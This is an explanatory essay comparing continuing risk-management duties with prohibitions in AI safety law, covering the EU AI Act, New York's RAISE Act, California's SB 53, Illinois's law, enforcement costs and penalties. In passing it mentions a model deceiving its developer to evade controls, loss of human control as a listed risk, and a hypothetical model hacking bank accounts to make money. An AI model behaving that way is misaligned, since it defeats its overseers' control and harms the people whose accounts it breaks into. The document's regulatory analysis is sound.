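# Continuing Duties or Checkable Prohibitions in AI Safety Regulation

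## Duties, prohibitions and output requirements

AI safety regulation consists of laws that try to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, from a faked photograph of one person to an attack on thousands that a system helped to plan. Lawmakers have two main options. They can give developers a duty to keep assessing and reducing risk for as long as they build or offer a system, or they can prohibit particular acts, systems and results. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does both.

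One part of the Act applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), these companies must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. Another part, which has applied since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Lawmakers added this ban through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026).

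An inspector enforcing the duty would need the company's risk assessments, the test results behind them, a record of what the company did about the risks it found, and a view on how much mitigation is enough. The ban looks far easier to enforce, since the inspector could open the app, upload a test photograph and see what comes back. Enforcement might in fact be that simple for an app whose whole purpose is to undress people in photographs.

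But most image generators have some other purpose. Their providers (the companies that put them on the market) breach the ban only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and "reasonable and adequate" safeguards are missing. One image is not enough to establish either condition. The inspector has to find out how easily other users could get the same result, which filters and refusal training the provider had installed, how these compare with the state of the art, and what the provider did once users reported misuse. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the practical question for general-purpose tools is whether the safeguards are adequate and whether the provider can show it. Much of the evidence is therefore the same kind of internal record that the inspector would request under the duty.

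### Three kinds of rule

A continuing duty is a legal obligation to keep doing something, such as assessing and reducing risk, for as long as a company develops or offers a system. It usually takes the form of management-based regulation, in which firms must plan and run their own risk controls while a regulator supervises the planning and the controls. Under the approach Coglianese and Crum describe in *Leashes, not guardrails*, the firm writes an internal plan for finding and monitoring risks, puts protective procedures in place, documents its changes and keeps the plan up to date. Regulators or outside auditors may then inspect the plan and the records. Regulators already use this approach for food safety and chemical plant security, because the sites differ too much for a single set of technical instructions.

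A prohibition forbids an act, a use, a capability or a result. It is absolute if it has no exceptions and conditional if it applies only in stated circumstances. Rules called bans often have exceptions. The EU ban on sexual images does not apply if the person shown consents, and the provider of a general-purpose tool does not breach it if the tool has adequate safeguards. Even the parallel ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material allows police investigations and compliance testing.

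An output requirement sets a legal limit on what an AI system may produce, together with a test for checking it. The AI Act's rule on machine-readable marking is close to a pure example. It requires generative systems to label their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made, and since 2 December 2026 it has also applied to systems that were on the market before the rule began. Coglianese and Crum, who are otherwise sceptical of fixed rules for AI, give another possible example, a regulation requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis hotline. An inspector could check compliance by typing the request, although a full test would have to cover the many ways of phrasing it.

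Rules of all three kinds also differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a specific rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts. With a general standard, a regulator or judge decides afterwards whether someone took, say, "reasonable care" in a particular case. Schuett and colleagues, who call general standards "principles", contrast a requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure with a requirement that developers fine-tune their models with one named training method. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum. A requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities, without a fixed protocol, would fall somewhere between.

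### Three distinctions that often run together

People who argue about duties and prohibitions often treat three separate distinctions as one: whether a rule commands or forbids, whether it is specific or general, and whether it applies at one moment or continuously. They tend to picture a prohibition as a precise rule that an inspector can check once, and a duty as a vague rule that never ends.

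In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on the most capable AI models. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), provided that large developers "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This clause is worded as a prohibition, but checking compliance requires judging whether a risk is unreasonable. The New York State Senate's original print of 27 March 2025 used the same wording.

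This is a prohibition in form, and the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists it under the heading "Prohibition". Some of its parts are quite specific. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a smaller model derived from one at a computing cost above $5 million. Critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

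Most cases depend on the meaning of "unreasonable", which the bill does not settle. "Unreasonable risk" is not among the fourteen terms it defines. A developer who put the chance of critical harm at one in ten thousand could not tell from the text whether release was lawful, so the clause is in substance a general standard. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argues that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to determine what counts as unreasonable. That somewhat overstates the power, since the attorney general would have had to bring a civil action and persuade a court, but it is right that the attorney general would have helped determine what the rule required.

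A few lines before the prohibition, the same section of the bill required developers to put in place appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that released a model with safeguards too weak to meet this duty would in most cases have broken the prohibition as well, so wording the rule as a duty or a prohibition made little difference to what developers had to do.

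It was also unclear whether the clause applied at only one moment. The bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model as well as making it available to others. A model might look acceptable at release and become dangerous six months later, after someone publishes a reliable way around its safeguards. A developer that kept offering the model would arguably still be deploying it, and so would have to reassess the risk.

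*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, dates the enactment to 19 December 2025. The legislature removed the clause through an amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaces the whole article. The section that replaces the old list of obligations contains no equivalent clause. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, from the insurance publisher IRMI, describes the amended Act.

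The replacement does contain a prohibition, but a very different one. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a state office and has paid its share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years. An official can establish a breach by checking the office's records. But the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, so compliance is not evidence of whether the model is safe.

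The table sorts five rules by the three distinctions.

| Rule | Do or do not | Specific or general | Once or continuing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk | Do | General | Continuing |
| EU ban on sexual-image systems, applied to a general-purpose image tool | Do not | General on safeguards, fairly specific on the images | Continuing, because the provider must correct reported misuse |
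| Early RAISE clause on "unreasonable risk" | Do not | General on risk, specific on harm | At release, and arguably for as long as the model is in use |
| Amended RAISE Act: state a new model's release date and languages | Do | Specific | Once per model |
| Amended RAISE Act: no operation without a filed disclosure statement | Do not | Specific | Continuing, with renewal every two years |

Even a carefully worded ban can leave some of its content to be settled later. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's earlier prohibitions give practical examples, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the prohibitions authoritatively. Specificity is a matter of degree, and a rule can be specific about one element while leaving another open.

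### What a rule can attach to

Duties and prohibitions also differ in what they regulate. Lawmakers can choose among at least six points between building a model and the damage it causes.

- **Computing power used.** New York's threshold of 10^26 operations decides which models the RAISE Act covers. An inspector would check training records and bills for computing.
- **Process.** The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the first of which take effect in December 2027, require risk management as a "continuous iterative process" through a system's whole life. The evidence lies in plans, logs and minutes.
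- **Capability.** Under the amended RAISE Act, large developers must describe how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards in response. Someone has to test what the model can do.
- **Output.** The EU's marking rule applies to each generated image, video, sound or text, and an inspector can examine samples.
- **Use.** The AI Act bans social scoring, the rating of people on their behaviour or personal traits, by companies as well as governments, where the score leads to harmful treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. The same software might be lawful for another purpose, so the inspector must look at what happens to people because of their scores.
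- **Harm.** The amended RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours when a catastrophic risk has materialised and caused harm. The trigger is an event in the world.

The choice of what to regulate can matter more than how strictly a rule is worded. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems. The ban is clear, and an inspector could verify compliance from the input data. But because it restricts inputs rather than results, a model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race.

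One law may also use several of these points at once. New York used computing power to decide whom the law covered, then based the early prohibition on the risk of harm. The EU ban on sexual images deliberately avoids targeting capability. According to its recitals, which explain the law's aims, it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. The ban depends instead on a system's purpose, its foreseeable outputs, the safeguards around them and, for users, what they use the system for.

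### Two meanings of "verifiable output"

A demand for rules with "verifiable outputs" can refer to two kinds of output. One is what the model produces, such as an image with or without a machine-readable mark. The other is what the developer produces, such as a risk report or a safety framework (a written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks). A law that regulates the developer's documents can look checkable while barely changing how the model behaves.

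The transparency report required by the amended RAISE Act is only partly checkable. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. An official without technical expertise could check that these are included. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The same official could confirm that the summary is there, but could not tell from it whether the tests were thorough or the conclusions sound.

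Whether a company follows a required document is a separate question from whether the document exists or is adequate. The amended Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document or fails to comply with its own framework. Checking compliance with a framework requires access to the company's internal work, and a finding of compliance is only as useful as the framework itself, since a company that promises little can comply fully.

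The first draft of New York's bill required developers to write their safety protocols in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. It also required them to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to unredacted material. The Senate removed both provisions before the bill passed. They would have given the auditor a firmer basis for judging whether a company kept its promises. But the draft also required the promised protections to "appropriately reduce" the risk, and whether they did so would still have been a matter of judgement.

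### What the two sides want

Supporters of continuing duties want the law to make companies responsible for finding risks that no legislator has listed. Coglianese and Crum would require internal risk management with constant human oversight, and would let regulators or auditors inspect it. Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles and have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them. They would also build up regulators' expertise quickly and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. Supporters of prohibitions want the law to name systems and uses that no company may offer, however well it manages them. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) backed a ban on creating non-consensual sexual deepfakes because existing rules, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, mainly address their spread on platforms. Other campaigners have sought bans on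 facial recognition or a pause in AI research. Few of the writers rely on one approach alone. Coglianese and Crum accept fixed rules for well-understood risks, and Schuett and colleagues would write some requirements as specific rules from the start.

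## What each kind of rule costs to write, apply and prove

Schuett and colleagues propose that regulators move from broad principles to specific rules. How soon regulators should do this depends partly on cost. Much of the economic thinking about that cost goes back to *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), in which Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist, asks who pays to settle a law's content, and when. Lawmakers pay most of the cost of a specific rule at the start. A general standard is cheaper to write, but companies, regulators and judges then pay each time they have to work out what it requires.

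### Writing once or judging every time

Call the cost of writing a rule W and the cost of applying it once A. After n applications the total cost is W + nA. A specific rule has the higher W and the lower A, so it becomes the cheaper choice once

n > (W_rule − W_standard) / (A_standard − A_rule)

Suppose a specific rule costs 10 units to write and 0.1 each time it is applied, while a general standard costs 1 to write and 1 each time. The rule costs 9 units more to write but saves 0.9 per application, so their total costs are equal after 10 applications. After 100 applications, the rule has cost 20 units and the standard 101.

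These figures are invented, but they show how much the break-even point depends on the speed of technological change. If new techniques force lawmakers to write the rule three times, its writing cost rises to 30 and the break-even point rises to about 32 applications. A standard such as "take reasonable care" can keep the same wording while what it requires changes with the technology.

The small number of frontier AI companies seems at first to favour general standards. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a field dominated by a handful of developers and names five. A speed limit, by contrast, applies to millions of drivers every day.

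However, companies apply the law as well as courts, because they decide what it requires of them before they act. If five developers each release four models a year, they make 20 release decisions a year, and the specific rule in the example breaks even after six months. Even if lawmakers have to keep replacing it, each new version breaks even after about 11 applications, or just under seven months. If the only applications were two enforcement cases a year, the original rule would take five years to break even and would probably be out of date before then. So the number of developers matters less than how often each one makes a decision that the rule would settle.

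Applying a specific rule also takes work. To apply New York's threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer has to count the operations used in later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as in the original training. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and any exceptions they rely on.

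A general standard can become cheaper to apply over time. Once a court decides that reasonable care includes a particular test, other developers can rely on the decision. But this may happen too slowly to help much with AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in the United States, several years or even decades often pass between the filing of a claim for damages and a final judgment, and that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before a court rules. A 2032 ruling on the safeguards of a 2026 model might be of very little use to developers deciding what to do next. A regulator could publish guidance sooner, though it would then bear much of the cost of writing a specific rule.

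Some specific rules are cheap to write. A ban on training any model above a certain size would take one sentence. The expense comes from trying to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that nobody can yet do this for frontier AI, and that no set of rules could ensure safety short of a global ban on models beyond some level of capability. If Weil is right, regulators can write a crude rule cheaply but not an adequate one, and the losses from the crude rule's mistakes will exceed what is spent on writing and applying it.

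### The cost of mistakes

A specific rule can cover harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Under the New York law, only a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a safety framework. A company with revenue of $490 million would be exempt even if its model were just as dangerous as a larger company's, while a company above the threshold would have to publish a framework even if its models were harmless. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would close part of this gap by also covering developers of any size that had spent more than $1 billion on models within a three-year period. Legislators are considering this change before the original law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

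With a general standard, the mistakes come from the people who apply it. A company that is unsure what the standard requires may hold back a useful model, or it may talk itself into releasing a dangerous one. Courts can also make mistakes. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a claimant usually cannot recover for an "unforeseeable" injury, and that judges sometimes stretch this word to avoid a result they think unfair. They expect courts in different US states to disagree about whether a developer is responsible when someone else misuses its model.

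Courts judge care largely by comparison with established precautions, and Weil worries that in AI those precautions may not be good enough. A developer could release a model with the best available safeguards, knowing they would probably fail, and still win in court.

Both rules and standards can be accurate or inaccurate. Kaplow separates the question of when lawmakers settle a law's content from the question of how detailed the law is. Lawmakers can write a specific rule with many categories and exceptions if they are willing to pay for the work, and a judge can apply a general standard crudely.

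The calculation can also include mistakes. If the specific rule's mistakes cost 0.5 units more per application than the standard's, the saving per application falls from 0.9 to 0.4 units, and the break-even point rises from 10 applications to 23. If the rule's mistakes cost 0.9 units more, it never breaks even. If the standard's mistakes cost 0.9 units more instead, the rule breaks even after 5 applications.

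For the most severe risks, the harm that a rule fails to prevent far outweighs the cost of drafting it or of a year of lawyers' time. An attack could kill thousands of people, so the choice depends on which kind of rule is more likely to prevent one. Developers know far more than regulators about their own models, which favours a standard that obliges them to use that knowledge. But they also profit from concluding that a model is safe, which favours a limit that they cannot interpret for themselves. Kaplow's economic model doesn't show which effect is larger, and nobody has measured this for frontier AI.

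### When a crude limit works better

Economists have usually preferred taxes and liability to outright limits, because they let a company that benefits greatly from a harmful activity pay for the harm and carry on. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue that limits can be cheaper to enforce. Their example is Sunday alcohol sales. A Sunday tax would let people who badly want a drink pay extra for it, but shops could record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to go through the books to catch them. If Sunday sales are illegal, the inspector only has to drive past and see whether the shop is open, and any passer-by can do the same and complain.

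The model compares what an enforcer gains from winning a case with what the case costs. Suppose winning is worth 5 and proving a breach in court costs 3. Finding a shop that breaks a ban on Sunday opening costs nothing, but finding an unpaid tax costs another 4. The enforcer will pursue a breach of the ban, which costs 3 in total, but not an unpaid tax, which costs 7. If winning were worth 8, the tax would be enforceable and would be the better policy, since the most valuable businesses could keep operating. If winning were worth only 2, neither policy would work.

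Glaeser and Shleifer argue that raising the reward for winning, for instance by paying whistleblowers, also encourages enforcers to bring bad cases. They add that a clear limit makes it easier for superiors to check an enforcer's work. The point about supervision also applies to AI. If an inspector accepts a developer's weak risk assessment, a supervisor may struggle to tell whether the inspector made a reasonable judgement, lacked the expertise or gave in to the developer.

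Other parts of the model apply less well to AI. It assumes that discovering a breach of a limit costs nothing. That is roughly true for an app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs, since anyone can find and report it, but not for an AI model that a company trains in secret or uses only internally. The model also assumes that the whole industry, left alone, does more harm than good, so that closing it down is better than failing to regulate it. Many people would accept this about undressing apps, but far fewer about general-purpose AI.

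Crude limits also encourage evasion. Glaeser and Shleifer report that when Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, the banks got the same result through elaborate swap contracts with Western partners. An AI developer could similarly evade a computing threshold by stopping a training run just below it.

### Proving a breach

The cost of proof depends on what the enforcer has to show. In one case that van der Merwe and colleagues imagine, a developer releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people could misuse it and without effective safeguards. Someone then uses the model to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of damage.

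A victim who sues for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, has to identify the missing precaution and persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have taken it and that it would have prevented the damage. The developer can reply that the attacker would have got around the safeguard or used another company's model. It can also argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, although this is harder when developers have warned publicly about such misuse. Many victims would never get this far. Someone whose bank password is stolen, for example, may never learn that the thief used AI or which model it was.

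Weil adds that courts ask a narrow question about care. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether anyone should have released such a model at all. A prohibition can address the question of release directly.

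Under a specific ban, the enforcer has to prove only that the forbidden act took place. For instance, to enforce New York's ban on operating without a filed disclosure statement, the state needs no evidence about precautions, causes or harm. Few AI bans are this simple, and the EU ban on sexual images is not one of them, at least for general-purpose tools.

Comparing a negligence claim with a specific ban also exaggerates the difference between duties and prohibitions, because the comparison changes the enforcer as well as the kind of rule. A regulator enforcing a statutory duty to assess and reduce risk generally does not have to wait for harm or prove what caused it. It does have to prove that the assessment or safeguards were inadequate, which is hard, but a victim suing for negligence has to prove harm and causation as well.

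Lawmakers can reduce the burden further by making the company produce the evidence. In September 2026 US senators were discussing a federal duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The EU already has a similar power over general-purpose models. Refusing a request for information is punishable in itself, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

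Specific rules can also help victims who sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if a developer has broken a law designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The victim still has to prove that the breach caused the harm. Complying with the law does not usually protect the developer to the same extent, since courts may decide that reasonable care required more.

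Ramakrishnan goes further, proposing that courts adopt a "malfunction doctrine" borrowed from the law on defective products. If a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the victims could take their case to a jury without identifying the missing precaution. Liability would still be based on negligence, but proving it would be more like proving that a prohibition had been broken.

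Ramakrishnan otherwise defends negligence, arguing that a flexible standard suits models that can do so many different things. But the article also identifies a serious problem, which is that liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, because an internal test that reveals a dangerous capability could become evidence in a later lawsuit. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating risks properly. A ban on models with some dangerous capability could create the same incentive, unless the law also required developers to test for it.

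### Fair notice

Many lawyers object to vague duties as unfair as well as costly. People should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and a regulator should not be able to invent the requirement afterwards. In the United States, courts can refuse on constitutional grounds to enforce a law that is too vague to give fair warning. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" steps under the Senate proposal. From that wording, a developer would not know whether three weeks of outside testing was enough or whether it needed three months.

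Defenders of general duties can answer that US tort law, the law on compensation for injuries, already imposes one on everyone. It requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that this already covers frontier developers. Courts decide what reasonable care means by looking at earlier decisions, expert opinion and industry customs. Frontier developers are also unusually well equipped to interpret a vague rule, because they employ many of the leading experts on the risks and are few enough that a regulator could discuss its expectations with each one.

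This answer works less well for AI than for driving or medicine, where customs are old and well tested. In a 2024 letter to California legislators that Weil quotes, the developer Anthropic described best practices in AI safety as "the subject of original scientific research". Researchers are still developing these practices, so a company cannot learn much from them in advance about what the law requires.

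The strength of the objection depends on what happens after a breach. If the regulator first tells the company what is wrong and fines it only if it fails to correct the problem, the company has notice before it is fined. The objection is much stronger if the regulator can impose a large fine for a past decision that looked defensible when the company made it. Lawmakers could also promise not to punish companies that follow published guidance, but somebody would have to write the guidance and keep it up to date.

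### Penalties and deterrence

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer could gain $100 million by skipping two months of safety work. A $1.5 billion fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay were above about 7%, but a $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay.

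The chance of punishment is the chance that someone notices the breach multiplied by the chance that the enforcer can then prove it. If a regulator notices half of all breaches and can prove half of those, the chance of punishment is 25%. A rule whose breaches are easy to see and prove can therefore deter companies with a smaller fine.

The table applies several maximum fines to a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, which is about $137 million a day.

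| Law or proposal | Maximum fine | Amount for this company | Equivalent in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $3.5 billion | 26 days |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
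| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| Proposed US federal bill | $250,000 per violation per day | $7.5 million after 30 days, $91 million after a year | 79 minutes, 16 hours |

Stan gives the EU ceiling for model duties, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the New York caps. The daily fine comes from a Senate bill that Mills (2026) describes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At that rate, a single violation would have to continue for more than 16 years for the fines to reach the EU ceiling.

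Total state fines could exceed these figures, because the figures apply to each violation and the total depends on how a court counts violations. If a developer ignored its safety framework for three models, that might be one violation or three. Even so, a state would need to prove 1,500 violations at $1 million each to match the lower EU ceiling. New York's proposed amendments would increase penalties considerably, since fines of $3 million a day for a repeat violation would reach $90 million in 30 days. Punishment may also become more likely, as New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

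The EU sets a higher maximum fine for prohibited practices than for breaches of duty. This makes more sense as a judgement about how serious the conduct is than as a way to deter it. Breaches of duty are usually harder to detect and prove, so they should need the larger fine to deter companies equally. The higher maximum for prohibited practices also fits the concern about fair notice, since a very large fine is easier to justify when the company could have known exactly what was forbidden. That justification is weaker for bans that depend on what was "reasonable".

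These are maximum fines, and actual fines may be much lower. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. If the company in the table earned a fifth of its revenue there, losing the market for a year would cost it $10 billion in revenue, nearly three times the highest fine.

Financial penalties of every kind become less effective as the possible harm grows. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once damages would bankrupt it, it has no further financial reason to prevent a larger disaster. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by imposing fines or stopping a release before anyone is hurt. Weil instead proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should make the developer pay punitive damages (an amount beyond the victim's loss) that reflect the larger risk.

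This works only if such near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only 10 times that amount if there are 10. In the second case, developers would have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. If near misses are that rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

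## How a continuing safety duty binds a developer

How likely a developer is to pay one of these fines depends on what its duty requires from day to day. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, and keep the models and the hardware behind them adequately secure. The evaluations must use state-of-the-art methods and include deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave. Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk may remain.

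Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. Companies that refuse, as Meta did in 2025, still have the duty and must show the Commission that they meet it by other adequate means.

### One model under the EU duty

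Suppose a company is about to train a model with 3 × 10^25 computational operations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides.

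If the company has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, it must settle its safety framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. The framework sets out when the company will run quick tests during development, for instance after each doubling of the computing used, and the company then does a full assessment before release. Every signatory must look for systemic risks, including four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. In most cases, independent outside evaluators must also test the model.

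The Code sets no numerical ceiling on risk, and the company decides how much risk is acceptable. For each risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do. A lower tier for biological weapons might cover a model that helps trained biologists work faster, and a higher tier might cover one that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now. The company also describes the safeguards for each tier, explains why the remaining risk would be acceptable, and leaves a safety margin.

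A signatory may go on developing, offering or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, which is close to a prohibition. If tests put the model in the beginner tier and the planned safeguards prove easy to evade, the company must either strengthen them and reassess the risk, or restrict or withhold the model. The condition is strict, but the company applies it using criteria that it wrote itself.

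When the company releases a model, it files a report with the AI Office that covers the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. For its most capable models it must update the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It must do so sooner if something seriously undermines the earlier reasoning, such as a new way around the safeguards. The company must also repeat the full assessment before users get any new tools for the model that would materially change what it can do. It must review the framework at least once a year.

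The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

An official could tell whether a six-monthly update was late by checking the date. To know that an earlier update was due, the official would have to learn of a new way around the safeguards and judge whether it was serious enough to undermine the company's reasoning.

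### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue, a threshold New York also uses. The framework must cover ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, outside assessment and the risks of the company's internal use of its models.

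For each topic, though, the company only has to describe how it "approaches" the matter. The Act sets no minimum amount of outside assessment, for example, so a company that wrote that it seldom used outside assessors would arguably comply. The Act also has no equivalent of the Code's rule against proceeding when the risk is unacceptable. The legislature declared in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make this a duty. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a duty on developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, but the governor vetoed it in 2024 (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025).

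SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the incident is reportable even if nobody was hurt, provided that it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is reportable under this provision only if it results in death or injury, however dangerous the model is.

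The public will not see these filings, because the Act exempts them from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The privacy association IAPP reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into close alignment with California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists much the same contents for the frameworks under both laws, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use. The RAISE Act's main additions are a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a disclosure statement that a large developer must keep on file.

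Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other US jurisdiction required this at the time, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to disclose information to the state and protect whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027, and those covering frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028. The accounting firm KPMG describes the audits as annual "compliance audits", which suggests that an auditor will mainly check whether a company did what it had to do, and not necessarily whether its framework was good enough.

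The table separates what anyone can check from what requires inside access or judgement.

| Law | Checkable on its face | Needs access to the company | Needs judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Notification, framework and model report arrived on time | Whether the company ran the tests it reported | Whether the tiers are appropriate and the remaining risk is acceptable |
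| California, SB 53 | Framework is public and covers ten topics; release report is complete | Whether the company followed its framework; whether it left out an incident | Whether a statement about risk was misleading |
| New York, RAISE Act | Framework and release report are public; disclosure statement is current | Whether the company followed its framework; when it learned of an incident | Whether a risk summary gives a fair picture |
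| Illinois, from 2028 | Framework is public; an audit took place this year | Whether the auditor saw the important records | Whether the audit was thorough and the auditor independent |

Only the EU row includes whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A regulator in California or New York might well form a view on this, but a company that published a complete framework and followed it would have a strong defence even if the framework was weak.

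### Held to one's own plan

The largest AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks before any state required them, as the California legislature acknowledged. Now a company that breaks a promise in its framework can also be breaking the law. Suppose Company A promises that two outside groups will test every new model for four weeks, while Company B promises only to do testing appropriate to the risk. If both test their next model for three weeks, A has broken the law and B probably has not.

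Such a law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring the framework to address thresholds and safeguards, and by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban on false or misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A company can also change its plan, but SB 53 requires it to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Company A could apparently drop its second outside group on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The Act would not stop the release, though an attentive reader might notice the change, because the report due on release would have to summarise the company's risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement.

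The EU duty is harder to escape by writing a weak framework. A company that signs the Code also writes its own framework, but Article 55 separately requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission can therefore argue that a company broke the law even though it followed its framework, because the framework was inadequate. California's attorney general has no comparable argument under SB 53.

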